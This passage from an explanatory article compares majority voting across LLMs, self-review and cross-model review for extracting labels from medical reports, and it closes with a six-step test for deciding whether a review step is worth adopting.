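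Voting worked where the models made different mistakes. On the patients' other medicines, the three models made 5, 9 and 11 errors, and the consensus made 4. On walking aids, they made 5, 6 and 7, and the consensus made 6, probably because the models misread the same reports. Overall, the consensus was wrong on 36 of the 540 values. If the models had made mistakes at the same rates but independently, two or more would have been wrong on about 17.

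The study is small, and Poser and colleagues tuned the prompt on the same 30 reports they used for the final count, so the error rates would probably be higher on new reports. They also left out three values on which no two models agreed. They rechecked the 36 errors and judged only 8 to be real mistakes. Most of the others were small differences in dates or defensible readings. They did not recheck the single models' errors this way, so the 8 is not comparable to o3-mini's 52.

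The consensus triples the number of calls, though a single run over the 30 reports cost less than a dollar. Poser and colleagues did not compare the consensus with a review or with three answers from one model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using different companies' models and how much from voting.

Voting can also do harm, because the majority may be wrong when a single answer was right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested votes of five answers on small models. Voting only when it would help did better than always voting in all 12 comparisons, and used less than a third of the computation. This is an upper limit, because no real system has that information in advance. A practical selector, which used signals from the first answer to decide whether to vote, skipped between 45% and 99% of the votes.

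The evidence comparing review with voting is mixed, and most of it comes from mathematics. In Mirzaei's experiments with equal budgets, voting did better than self-inspection in all 18 comparisons, though often within the margin of error. *CoRefine* (2026) reports the opposite for a procedure that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On most of its tests, the procedure matched or beat a vote over 20 answers while using between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. On one set of hard competition problems, it scored 11.7 points higher than the vote with almost the same number of tokens. It may have done better because it is much more selective than a fixed instruction to review every answer.

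A different model can also review the answer, or the same model can review it in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for the new session on the grounds that models correct errors in a user's text that they miss in their own, but it does not measure that effect directly. A second model has different tendencies but adds no new facts, and in Tao and colleagues' study, models that reviewed each other's film ratings mostly made the ratings worse. For labels, it is simpler to have the second model answer without seeing the first model's output. Disagreement then marks a case as doubtful, and the first model's explanation cannot mislead the second.

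External feedback, such as a database error message, is the best option where it exists. For the woman who fell, the pharmacy's records would show when she last collected apixaban, and a program could calculate when those tablets should have run out. If the note had not mentioned that she had run out, rereading it would not have revealed this.

Cases with no outside check and no agreement between models should go to a person, and a good measure of uncertainty reduces how many need that review. In the exam results, someone who checked the 28% of GPT-4o's answers with the lowest token probabilities would have seen 87% of its errors.

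### A short test before adopting a review

1. **Write down the rule for abandoning the review before seeing any results.** It should say how many more answers the review must fix than break, and which cheaper method it has to beat.
2. **Set aside labeled cases.** They must play no part in writing the prompts or choosing the cut-off for doubt. If one patient has several notes, keep them all on the same side of the split.
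3. **Run the alternatives at equal cost.** Reviewing 200 doubtful cases takes 200 calls. The same calls would re-generate all 200 answers once, or give the 100 most doubtful cases two more answers each for a three-way vote. To compare votes of different sizes, Mirzaei generated 16 answers per question once and drew smaller groups from them at random, which avoids a new set of calls for each size.
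4. **Log every answer before and after the review, and count unreadable replies separately.** *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that the share of replies from which a program can extract an answer may itself change between the passes. A review that only repairs the format will then look like one that corrects errors. A stricter output format would do the same job with one call.
5. **Allow one review at most.** Add a second only if it beats a single review on the cases set aside. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the gains from up to three rounds of refinement were small for the extra tokens they used.
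6. **Apply the rule.** Drop the review if its lead in fixes over breaks could easily be chance, or if an alternative does as well for the same cost.

In the 200 doubtful cases above, the review would fix 20 answers and break 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If the review fixed 12 and broke 8, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half of the time, and the review should be dropped.

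Fixes and breaks may not matter equally. If doctors rely on the label to decide whether a head injury needs an urgent scan, wrongly changing "yes" to "no" could be dangerous. Zhang suggests weighting breaks by their harm relative to the benefit of a fix, though he did not test any weights. With 20 fixes and 5 breaks, the review stops being worthwhile once a break does four times as much harm as a fix does good.

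Once the review is in use, a person can monitor it by checking only the cases in which it changed the answer, ideally without knowing which answer came first. A new model or a reworded prompt can change both rates, so the review needs a new test after either change.
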